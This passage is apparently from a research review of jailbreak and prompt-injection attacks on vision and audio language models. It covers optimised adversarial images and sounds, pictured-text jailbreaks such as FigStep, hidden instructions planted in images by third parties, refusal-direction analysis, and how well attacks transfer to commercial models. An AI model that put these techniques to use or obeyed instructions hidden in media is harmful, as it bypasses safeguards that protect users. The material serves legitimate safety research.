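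One possible defense is to keep the image apart from the rest of the model. Kim and colleagues tested a partial separation, although their purpose was to improve accuracy. They trained versions in which image positions couldn't collect information from other positions inside the language model. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the average score for reading charts and documents fell from 27.4 to 10.7. With 7 billion parameters it fell only from 31.8 to 27.6, so some separation may be practical in larger models. But in both versions the text could still draw on the image, which it must do for the model to answer questions about the picture. An attacker's instruction in the image can reach the text by the same path.

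Shayegani and colleagues tested how a third party could exploit this path. A user asked for help with an everyday text, such as a cover letter, while the context included an attacker's image. LLaVA included the attacker's content in its answer in 75% to 81% of attempts, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 in 36% to 42%. Hidden commands unrelated to the user's request rarely worked. They also found that Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed instructions written visibly in pictures, while Bing often ended the conversation when given the same instructions as text. These are isolated examples from 2023, but they suggest that a developer can protect the text input and still leave the image input open.

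Text from outside, such as a web page or email, causes the same problem because it also enters the context alongside the developer's instructions. Removing image input therefore wouldn't solve the problem, but image input does add another route for attacks, which is harder to inspect than text.

### Do discrete image tokens close the gap?

Early-fusion models such as Chameleon seem to avoid the first weakness. Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a picture into 1,024 vectors and then replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, a step called *quantisation*. The language model receives only embeddings from its own table, so no picture can give it an arbitrary soft prompt.

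Quantisation also blocks gradients. Suppose the list has only two entries, 0 and 1, and the tokenizer computes 0.30 for some part of a picture. A small change to the pixels might raise the value to 0.31, but the nearest entry is still 0, so the model's output doesn't change. The slope is zero, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the pixels. If the value passes 0.5, the entry jumps to 1, and there is no slope at the jump either. The attacker has to search over separate options again, as with words.

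Rando and colleagues worked around this by training a small differentiable network to imitate the tokenizer's quantisation step. They put the network in place of that step and sent the gradient through it to the pixels. One version directly predicts the embedding that the language model would receive. The other predicts a probability for each possible token and gives the language model a mixture of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If it assigns 70% to one token and 30% to another, the model receives 70% of the first embedding plus 30% of the second.

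One study optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests and compared the results with GCG, the standard text attack. The probability version of the image attack succeeded on 57 requests (71.3%) and GCG on 51 (63.8%). Two random samples of 80 would often differ by this much even if both attacks were equally effective.

A bigger problem is that this test still used the stand-in for the image tokenizer, which gave the language model mixtures of embeddings that the real Chameleon never receives. When Rando and colleagues restored the normal tokenizer, the image attack's success rate fell to 47.5%, or 38 requests. The text attack doesn't use the image tokenizer, so its 51 successes should be unaffected, which puts it 13 requests ahead of the image attack on the unmodified model.

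The version that predicts embeddings did even worse, with its success rate falling from 70.0% with the stand-in to zero without it. Its images apparently worked only as soft prompts, and quantisation destroyed their effect. The study's headline figure of 72.5%, for a single image used with many requests, also comes from this version. The probability version's results depended heavily on one setting. Other values of that setting gave success rates between 12.9% and 46.8% with the stand-in, and between zero and 36.0% without it.

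The claim that images needed a third of the computation is also a little generous. Both attacks took about 100 steps. Rando and colleagues counted the additional tokens that the model had to process and assumed that a backward pass costs three times as much as a forward pass. They arrived at 400,000 units for an image and 1,060,000 for GCG, a ratio of 2.65. By their own description, though, GCG makes one backward pass over 20 tokens per step, which gives 2,000 backward token operations in total, while they list 20,000. With this corrected, the calculation is

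image: 100 × 1,024 × (1 + 3) ≈ 410,000

GCG: 100 × 20 × (512 + 3) = 1,030,000

and the ratio is 2.5. The true saving could be larger, because the count leaves out the words of the request and the target answer, which GCG has to process again for each of its 512 candidates per step. On the other hand, it also leaves out the cost of training the stand-in.

Discrete tokens therefore remove only part of the weakness. They rule out unconstrained soft prompts and make the search harder, but an attacker with a good stand-in can still find an image that works on the real model for nearly half of the requests. *Q-MLLM* (2025) proposes quantisation as a defence and reports that the attacker's loss soon stops falling, because small steps don't change which entries the quantiser selects. A search whose gradients stop at the quantiser would likely fail this way, so the result doesn't rule out an attack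 that uses a stand-in.

The other two weaknesses don't depend on continuous embeddings. If a tokenizer's weights are public, an attacker can look for an ordinary-looking picture that produces the same tokens as a harmful one. Chameleon also processes image and text tokens in one sequence, so the weakness of a shared context remains. Rando and colleagues caution that Chameleon was the only open model family of its kind at the time and often refused harmless requests, so its behaviour may not be typical.

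### Sound and video

Most of this argument also applies to sound. A recording is a list of numbers that an attacker can change in small steps. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 numbers, slightly more than the 150,528 colour values in an input image for MiniGPT-4. An audio encoder and a connecting layer turn the recording into embeddings, which go into the same sequence as the text embeddings.

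Geng and colleagues used the same method to build sounds for Qwen-Audio, a model that accepts audio and text. The model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the AdvBench requests when they were typed, 61.4% when they came as an optimised sound with no text, and up to 76.2% when harmless text accompanied the sound. The rate for sound alone was higher than the rate for images alone on four of the five vision-language models. These results support the view that the weakness comes from joining an encoder to a language model and isn't specific to images.

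But this result comes from one audio model. The comparison also has no spoken equivalent of FigStep, such as a person reading the request aloud, so it isn't clear how much of the effect required optimisation. The sounds started as random noise and didn't have to seem ordinary to a listener. The result is therefore more relevant to a user who uploads a file than to a third party who has to hide an attack in music or speech.

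Evidence on audio and video is limited. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated in March 2026, 9 involve audio and only 4 specifically target video. Zhang and colleagues' attack needed smaller changes for videos than for photographs, but models usually process only some of a video's frames, so an attacker who doesn't know which ones may have to alter the whole video.

The problems caused by a shared context are also harder to fix when the input is speech. A developer could try to train a model never to obey instructions found in a picture, since users can type what they want. But a voice assistant has to obey instructions in its audio input, so it would need to tell its user's speech apart from the sound of a television or recording in the same room.

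## Why does safety training on text not fully cover images?

A model can give a harmful answer to an image even if nobody has optimised the pixels. Models have refused a request typed as text, then complied when the same request came as a picture that a person could easily understand. The usual explanation is that models learn to refuse mostly from text, so a model can understand what a picture asks for without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this kind of failure *mismatched generalisation* in a 2023 study of text-only jailbreaks.

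*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) argues that training on pictures gives image embeddings the right meaning for the language model but doesn't extend its safety training to them. If so, a model that understands a request equally well as a picture and as text should refuse the picture less often. Equal understanding matters here because a model that misreads a picture may give a useless answer without refusing.

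### Pictures of text

Gong and colleagues tested FigStep, an attack that shows the model a picture of the written request, on six open models with 500 harmful questions. It succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, far more often than the typed questions did. But the attack also rewords the question, and its written prompt encourages the model to continue, so the 82.5% doesn't measure the effect of the picture alone.

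FigStep's success rate varies widely across newer models. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested it with 313 requests. It succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, used different requests and judges and measured 3% on GPT-5.2 but 33% on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in the same family as Sonnet 4.5. Protection against text in images may therefore differ even between models from the same company.

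A cleaner test changes only whether the request is typed or shown in an image, and two 2026 studies found opposite results. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) moved whole instructions into images for three open models, which raised the success rate by an average of 11.6 percentage points over typed text. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) tested 20 models with requests written over unrelated meme pictures. On at least 15 of them, these requests succeeded less often on average than typed ones.

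Part of the difference may come from the choice of models. The increase in Lee and colleagues' study was largest for LLaVA, which Tan and colleagues didn't test, and smallest for Qwen. The backgrounds and requests also differed. A plain picture of text no longer reliably gets around a model's refusals, and some models even seem to refuse pictured requests more often than typed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 14.5% of harmful requests when they were typed and 3% to 5.5% when they were pictured, but it also refused 29% to 36% of harmless requests when they were pictured, compared with 14% when they were typed.

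### Harmless parts, harmful combination

A picture and a sentence can each be harmless but dangerous together. For example, a user might photograph two household cleaners that release poisonous gas when mixed and ask how much of each to put in a bucket. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced a benchmark called SIUO for such cases, identifies three abilities a model needs. It must combine the picture with the question (integration), know that the products react (knowledge) and conclude that it should warn the user rather than answer (reasoning). A filter that checks the picture and the sentence separately would find nothing wrong with either.

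In the cleaner example, a model can do harm because it understands too little, and might give a mixing ratio without noticing the danger. But when a user deliberately hides a harmful request by splitting it between a picture and a sentence, the model can't help until it has worked out what the user wants. Better understanding should make the first failure rarer, but it could make the second more common unless refusals improve too. Shayegani and colleagues' attack, which paired a vague question with a disguised picture, depended on the model understanding the combination.

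Chen and colleagues found that a picture's content, rather than its mere presence, weakened GPT-4o's refusals. The model complied with 1.3% of harmful requests sent without a picture and with none when an unrelated harmless picture accompanied them. The rate rose to 28.4% when the picture spread parts of the request over several panels.

They then kept the layout and instruction fixed but replaced the scenes related to each request with scenes made for other requests. This lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other models. A scene's relevance to the request seems to help the attack on some models, but it explains only part of the success even on Qwen3-VL-8B.

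### Safety lost when developers add vision

Adding vision could weaken refusals in two ways. The further training might change the language model's weights and erase some of what it learned about refusing. Or the weights might stay intact, but images might produce activations (the values inside the network) unlike those on which the model learned to refuse. In the first case, the model should also refuse fewer harmful typed requests than it did before vision was added, while in the second, its refusals of typed requests should not change.

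The evidence that safety is lost is stronger than the evidence for why. According to Chen and colleagues, VLGuard (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found that safety is weaker for visual input. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a vision module makes the underlying language model less safe. It attributes this to a shift in the model's activations away from those for text-only inputs. Correcting the activations while the model runs, with no further training, recovered much of the lost safety. That would be surprising if training had erased it, so the result favours the second explanation.

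FigStep's results support the same conclusion. Three of the six models it tested were versions of MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only the connecting layer, so any loss of safety in them can't come from changes to the language model's weights. If the six models count equally towards the 82.5% average success rate, these three must have averaged at least 65%, even if the attack always succeeded on the others. But MiniGPT-4 wasn't strict to begin with, since it complied 40% of the time when given an ordinary picture in Qi and colleagues' test.

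LLaVA's developers retrained its language model, so both causes could apply there. Many developers also do little safety training after adding vision. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of collecting unsafe images and says that the resulting models typically inherit most of their safety from the language model.

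### The refusal signal inside the model

Researchers can look for a model's tendency to refuse in its activations. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 how to find a *refusal direction* in a language model:

d = average(h when the model refuses) − average(h when it answers)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, usually at the end of the prompt. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction in which the activations move when the model refuses. Removing the component along this direction from the activations can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

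Refusal directions also affect how models respond to images. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) weakened or strengthened the refusal direction in three open models without changing the image. The models refused less often when the direction was weaker and more often when it was stronger, which shows that it helps cause refusals.

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction found using only text could distinguish unsafe images from safe ones. In the unaltered activations of three open models, it barely separated the two. In Gemma 3, both kinds of image moved the activations strongly *towards* refusal, although the hypothesis might suggest the opposite. The shift that all images share seems to hide the smaller difference between safe and unsafe ones.

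To remove the shared shift, D'Incà and colleagues measured the average activation for randomly coloured pictures and subtracted it from the activation for each image. This moved the activations for unsafe images towards refusal and those for safe images towards acceptance. The models had thus learned from text a distinction between safe and unsafe content that also applies to images, but it was hard to detect in the raw activations and can be present without affecting a model's response.

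A single direction may also be too simple a description. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites later work that found several safety-related directions, as well as signals that researchers could read from a model but that did not affect its behaviour. It also cites a study in which the refusal signal collapsed in the middle layers when the text and image conflicted.

### Six frontier models, with visual and textual attacks

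A May 2026 study by Azulay and colleagues is the most direct recent test because it compares visual attacks with textual counterparts. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The visual attacks were a picture code, scenes with a dangerous object replaced by a harmless one, pictures with a harmful word replaced, and picture riddles. The two replacement attacks share one textual counterpart.

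Three language models judged each answer, and an attack counted as successful if any of up to five attempts produced full compliance. For the riddles, it was enough if any combination of the available riddles worked:

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, text | 10.7% | 5.7% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
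| Code, image | 40.9% | 8.2% | 97.5% | 14.5% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Replacement, text | 8.1% | 16.9% | 58.8% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Replaced object, image | 4.1% | 11.5% | 52.0% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 35.6% |
| Replaced word, image | 12.9% | 14.4% | 32.8% | 48.6% | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Riddle, text | 39.6% | 24.5% | 67.9% | – | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Riddle, image | 13.8% | 13.2% | 52.2% | 6.3% | 38.4% | 29.6% |

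In the study's headline result, the picture code worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 for 65 of the 159 requests, and the textual code worked for 17. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%, so the picture code still succeeded more than three times as often.

The other models show no such gap on the code. On GPT-5.2, for instance, the difference between 8.2% and 5.7% is only four requests. The picture code succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the textual one on average across all six models, but Claude alone accounts for 5 of those points. The visual version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons in the table, and the textual version in the other 12. The size and direction of the gap in these results depend on the model and the attack, whereas Azulay and colleagues describe a systematic failure to extend safety training to images.

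On all five models tested with both versions, the riddles succeeded less often as images than as text, mainly because the models understood the images less well. Among the most successful combinations, Claude misunderstood the task in 25% of its answers to text riddles and 60% of its answers to visual ones. A low success rate may therefore mean that a model couldn't solve the riddle, not that its safety training worked. If so, these attacks could become more effective as models improve.

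Counting only attempts that ended in refusal or full compliance reduces the effect of misunderstandings. Among those, Claude complied with 23% of the picture codes and 4% of the textual codes, but 17% of the picture riddles and 37% of the textual riddles. So even with misunderstandings set aside, compliance was higher with pictures for codes but lower for riddles. The measure is rough, because a model may refuse a suspicious-looking puzzle without having solved it.

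Azulay and colleagues also measured the refusal-direction signal in Qwen3-VL-32B. It was strongest for harmful typed requests and weaker for openly harmful images, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers emphasise that the visual replacement attack, which replaces the object in a picture, nearly eliminates the signal. But replacing words in a text had a similar effect, so disguising the request seems to have mattered more than showing it as a picture.

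Azulay and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which converts activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. In Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the original dangerous object remained likely in the later layers even when a harmless object replaced it in the picture. They suggest that the dangerous meaning may emerge too late to trigger a refusal, but call this account preliminary. The two measurements come from models of different sizes, so they can't establish the order of events in either model.

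Two of the three judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the attacked models. The judges agreed unanimously on 84.3% of answers, and a majority vote limited the influence of any one judge. An appendix on the replaced-word attack also counts partial compliance as success, while the main method requires full compliance, so the figures for that attack may be less comparable with those for the others. Azulay and colleagues note that the results depend on how well an image generator drew the pictures.

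Simpler visual attacks sometimes worked better than elaborate ones. With up to five attempts, FigStep had a 45.9% success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 40.9% for the picture code, so Claude's weakness on images didn't require an unfamiliar code.

### Is it the image or the unusual format?

A rival explanation is that models handle any unfamiliar format badly, and an image is only one way to produce one. Gong and colleagues themselves list text-only jailbreaks that used ciphers or rare languages. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to vary the format and the type of input independently. Tan and colleagues came close by embedding requests in short stories, which they presented both as text and as comics. The table combines this experiment with their test of plain requests, averaged over three background pictures:

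| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, in a picture | Reworded request, typed | Story, typed | Story, as a comic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.5% | 2.5% | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.0% | 18.8% | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

The last three columns count a success if any of several versions worked, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. Putting a plain request in a picture lowered the success rate on all three models. Adding a story to typed text raised it by 27 to 73 percentage points. Turning the story into a comic then lowered it by 7 points on Gemma, but raised it by 3 on Qwen and 21 on Llama. The story had a larger effect than the picture on every model.

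Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4o also suggest that the format of the text in an image matters. The model never complied in their FigStep test, which used plain text in images, but it complied with 81% to 83% of requests when it first had to decode the text. Both attacks used images, so the image alone can't explain the difference. The accompanying instructions also differed, so decoding may not be the only cause.

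Models also treat text and images differently when there is nothing to refuse. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered according to the passage more often when it was shown as an image, while two LLaVA models did so more often when it was given as text. Changing how Qwen2.5-VL prepared its images reversed which format it followed more often. Some of the differences in refusal may therefore come from how a model reads images in general, rather than from gaps in its safety training.

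Safety training can also fail to cover a new format when no image is involved. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes tests of models that can send commands to other programs. When the instructions encouraged using these programs, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times but also issued the forbidden command in 211 of those cases. This gap is in the output format rather than the input format, so it is only a parallel, but it suggests that mismatched generalisation isn't specific to images.

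The rival explanation can't easily account for Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the code, because both versions were unfamiliar and followed the same procedure, yet Claude refused 95% of the textual codes and only 46% of the picture codes. But the text version used invented words and the picture version used symbols, so either the image or the symbols could have caused the difference. Testing a picture of the textual code would separate the two. If Claude refused it as often as the picture code, the image would be responsible, and if Claude refused it as often as the typed version, the symbols would be.

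Researchers could also send harmless requests in each code. This would show how well the model decodes them and whether it refuses because the hidden request is harmful or because any coded message looks suspicious. Alternatively, Anthropic may have trained Claude on textual codes, a known jailbreak since 2023, but not on visual ones. The gap would then reflect which attacks the developer had prepared for, and a model trained on visual codes but not textual ones might be more vulnerable to text.

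## Does an image built against one model work on another?

The companies behind the most capable models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, keep the weights secret, so a gradient attack threatens these models only if an image optimised on an open model also works on them. Someone who has a model's weights and only wants forbidden answers can do better by changing the model directly than by using an image. Rando and colleagues got harmful answers from Chameleon for 81.3% of requests by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations, compared with 72.5% for their best image. Images optimised on a model's own weights still matter when a company runs an open model as a service, because a customer can download the same weights but can't edit the company's copy.

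Published transfer rates range from almost zero to more than 80%. Much of this variation comes from grouping together attacks that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse and attacks that make it describe something that isn't in the picture.

### Dropping refusals on open models

Qi and colleagues optimised images on each of three open models and tried them on the other two. In their test with 1,225 toxicity-provoking prompts, the classifier flagged these shares of the outputs:

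| Image optimised on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Every image made every model more toxic, but images made for a different model usually had a much smaller effect than the model's own image. The exception is the image from MiniGPT-4, which raised InstructBLIP's toxicity rate by 23 percentage points, compared with 27 for InstructBLIP's own image. Both models use the Vicuna language model and the same type of image encoder. LLaVA differs from them in both components, and their images raised its toxicity rate only a fifth to a quarter as much as its own image did.

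The table makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. Qi and colleagues made four images per source model, with different limits on the pixel changes, and reported the most effective one for each pair of source and target models. An attacker would have to try all four on the target to make the same choice. The attack also only had to make the model continue a nasty sentence, which a model can do without helping anyone do harm.

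Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, set a stricter goal. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, judged whether each answer was both harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims. They tested more than 40 open models, most of them from a collection called Prismatic, which combine different encoders, language models and training data. They optimised a separate image against each of 30 of these models. Each image succeeded on the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same encoder or language model.

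Optimising one image against eight models at once didn't help either. The image worked on all eight, even for new requests, but not on models outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between models that started with identical components and differed only in their later training:

- When the second model had seen additional training data, the image raised its score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.
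- When the second model was the attacked one after three passes through the training data instead of one, its score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.
- When the second model had gone through an extra stage of training for its projector, the image had no effect.

Rando and colleagues found that images optimised against Chameleon did not transfer. The images never worked on a larger version of the same model. On LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded for 10% of requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request in 80. A text suffix also optimised against Chameleon succeeded for 41.3% of requests on LLaVA-1.6. But a suffix optimised on 20 requests instead of 10 reached only 7.5%, so text transferred better but not reliably.

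Some reports of successful transfer depend on how researchers count success. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues that claimed transfer to several open models. The study counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success, and it didn't report how often the models gave such answers without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues took one of its examples, sent LLaVA the same request without an image, and got almost the same harmful answer. They also found that success rates could vary by about 10 points from random sampling alone, more than many of the differences Niu and colleagues reported.

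Rahmatullaev and colleagues later optimised images on three models and tested them on a fourth, and describe a trend towards transfer when the fourth was LLaVA. But LLaVA was by far the least strict of the four models even without an attack, so a much weaker attack may be enough to make it comply.

### UltraBreak

The best evidence that a refusal-removing image can transfer comes from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its attack, UltraBreak, optimises one image on Qwen2-VL, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and uses it for every request. A HarmBench classifier judged the answers and didn't count vague ones, or ones that only discussed the harmful subject, as successes. Across five other open models, the average success rate rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2% on AdvBench, and from 40.6% to 71.1% on SafeBench,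 a different set of requests.

The attack also includes a written prompt that tells the model how to begin its answer, and such a prompt can weaken refusals by itself. Cui and colleagues tested the prompt without the image on four of the five models:

| Target model | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, prompt only | AdvBench, prompt and image | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, prompt only | SafeBench, prompt and image |
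|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the prompt accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, and on SafeBench the model complied slightly less often with the image than without it. The image did raise compliance in the other three models. Two of them are related to the source model, but GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer. Cui and colleagues removed the image instead of replacing it with an ordinary picture, so part of the increase could come from having any picture at all.

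They also compared UltraBreak with three earlier attacks. UMK, which optimises an image and a text together, succeeded for 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the source model but averaged only 20.0% on the other five. That is below their 40.6% without an attack, and it fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found. The method of Qi and colleagues averaged 41.5%, but its image had also failed on the source model, so this result is weak evidence about transfer. FigStep, which needs a new picture of text for each request but no optimisation, averaged 66.5%, within 5 points of UltraBreak.

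The gains were smaller on commercial models. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid providers banning them. The average success rate on three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) rose from 20% to 32%. It rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, so the increase on GPT-5 would be a single request. UltraBreak shows that an image can transfer between open models of moderate size, but not that it can remove refusals from a leading commercial model.

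*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports higher rates on older commercial models. Images optimised on Qwen-VL got unsafe answers to an average of 17.0% of requests on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier image attack averaged 6% to 12%, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary images. The gap between the two attacks suggests that the newer images had some effect. The size of that effect is hard to judge because the rate on Gemini ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% depending on the set of requests used.

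### Changing what a closed model sees

Attacks on perception transfer much better. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs so that each would look to a model like a different, randomly chosen target picture. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) They had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they used five open models, mostly image encoders such as CLIP, and made each photograph's features resemble those of its target picture in all five. They limited the change in any pixel value to 16/255.

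They then asked each commercial model for a short description of the altered photograph and of the target picture. GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. The table compares their attack with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average:

| Commercial model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
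| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These rates aren't far below the average of 86.3% on six open models. Chance can't explain them, because one of the weaker methods in the comparison succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on any of the first six commercial models tested, so unrelated pictures very rarely reach a score of 0.5. The criterion is still lenient in one respect, because it doesn't require the original subject to disappear from the description. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the original subject was much harder than adding a new one.

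Newer models aren't consistently safer. The success rate was lower on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, but higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that another attack of this kind had a success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Making a model report a subject the attacker chose is harder than making it misdescribe an image. The attack in *SGHA-Attack* (2026) fooled Claude 3.5 in 67% of attempts but made it report the intended subject in only 26%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer was weaker to commercial models than to open ones. To compensate, it combined several source models and randomly varied the image during the search.

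These methods have improved quickly. Jia and colleagues compared their attack with several earlier ones, using the same source models and the same limit on pixel changes. Across six commercial models, the average success rate was 0.1% for Chain of Attack, 34.8% for M-Attack and 75.0% for their own. Better methods might also make jailbreaks transfer more often, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible.

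### Does the goal explain the disagreement?

An image's purpose explains a large part of whether it works on another model. Images meant to change what a model perceives succeed on recent GPT and Claude models in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, while UltraBreak's jailbreak images had almost no effect on GPT-5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests used different models and success criteria, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

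An image that makes one model misdescribe it should be more likely to work on other models than an image that jailbreaks one. Developers train all these models to describe ordinary pictures correctly, so they must all learn to recognise a cat, and an image with enough of a cat's features may look like one to many of them. No ordinary picture means "stop refusing", so an image that has this effect has to exploit a peculiarity of a particular model, and there is no reason to expect other models to share it. A jailbreak also has to overcome safety training and any filters the company has added, whereas a request for a description gives the model nothing to refuse.

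It could also matter that Jia and colleagues made a separate image for each target picture, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would work for every request. This doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the separate images that Rando and colleagues made for each request didn't transfer either. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) also reports strong results on commercial models for perception attacks that use universal perturbations, meaning changes that work on many different pictures.

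Model size may also affect transfer. Cui and colleagues suggest that UltraBreak failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because these models are far larger than the one used to make the image. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger source model and worsened with a larger target. But Jia and colleagues used even smaller source models, including one with 1 billion parameters, and still changed the output of the largest commercial models. A size difference may therefore make it harder to remove refusals, but it doesn't prevent transfer in general.

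The two goals also suit different attackers. A malicious user gains little from making a model see a forbidden picture in a harmless one, because the user could upload the forbidden picture directly unless a filter would block it. A third party does need the disguise. A dishonest seller, for example, might alter a product photograph so that a shopping assistant describes a better product, while human customers notice nothing odd.

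### Why refusal-removing images fail to transfer

Attacks may transfer because models share image encoders, which encoder-only attacks rely on. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks didn't transfer between models with the same encoder, so sharing one isn't enough for a jailbreak to transfer. A shared encoder may also be unnecessary for attacks that change what a model perceives. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't disclose their encoders, but it seems more likely that separately trained encoders learn similar features than that all three companies use one of the five models Jia and colleagues chose.

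A second explanation is overfitting. An image can be adjusted so closely to one model that it relies on details no other model has. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images are especially prone to this because there are so many more possible images than short texts. A search can therefore find an image that works against one model, or even eight, without exploiting anything the models have in common. In their experiments, attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, as this explanation predicts.

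UltraBreak provides a more direct test because it limits this freedom. During the search it moves, rotates and rescales the image at random, and it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards any answer close in meaning to the intended one instead of demanding exact words. Removing the limits on the image raised the SafeBench success rate on the source model from 81.6% to 89.8% but lowered the average on four other models from 71.8% to 52.0%, as overfitting would. On AdvBench the limits improved the results on the source model too, so they may also help the image work with new requests.

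The limits also caused shapes resembling letters to appear in the image, which had no visible structure without them. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because many models learn to read text in pictures. If they are right, the image works on other models partly because the limits reduce the freedom that made pixels attractive to an attacker.

But the number of possible images can't fully explain this. Jia and colleagues' limit on pixel changes still left a vast number of possible images, yet the images they found transferred to other models. They also varied the picture's brightness and colours during the search. In a smaller test, leaving out this step cut their average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%. So overfitting affects perception attacks too, but much less severely.

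The projector may account for some of the remaining difference. In the experiment with the extra training stage, both models started with the same encoder, language model and projector. In one of them, the developers trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. This extra stage stopped an image from transferring, even one optimised on eight closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way a model passes visual features to its language model is critical to transfer.

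This would also explain why perception attacks don't have this problem. They imitate the features of a real picture, and every developer trains the projector to convey what those features mean. A refusal-removing image instead depends on the exact embeddings that one projector produces, and a different projector may turn the same features into embeddings that don't have that effect. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the language models in the experiment also ended up with different weights. Qi and colleagues also found that the image built against MiniGPT-4 worked well on InstructBLIP, even though the developers had trained the two models' connecting parts separately.

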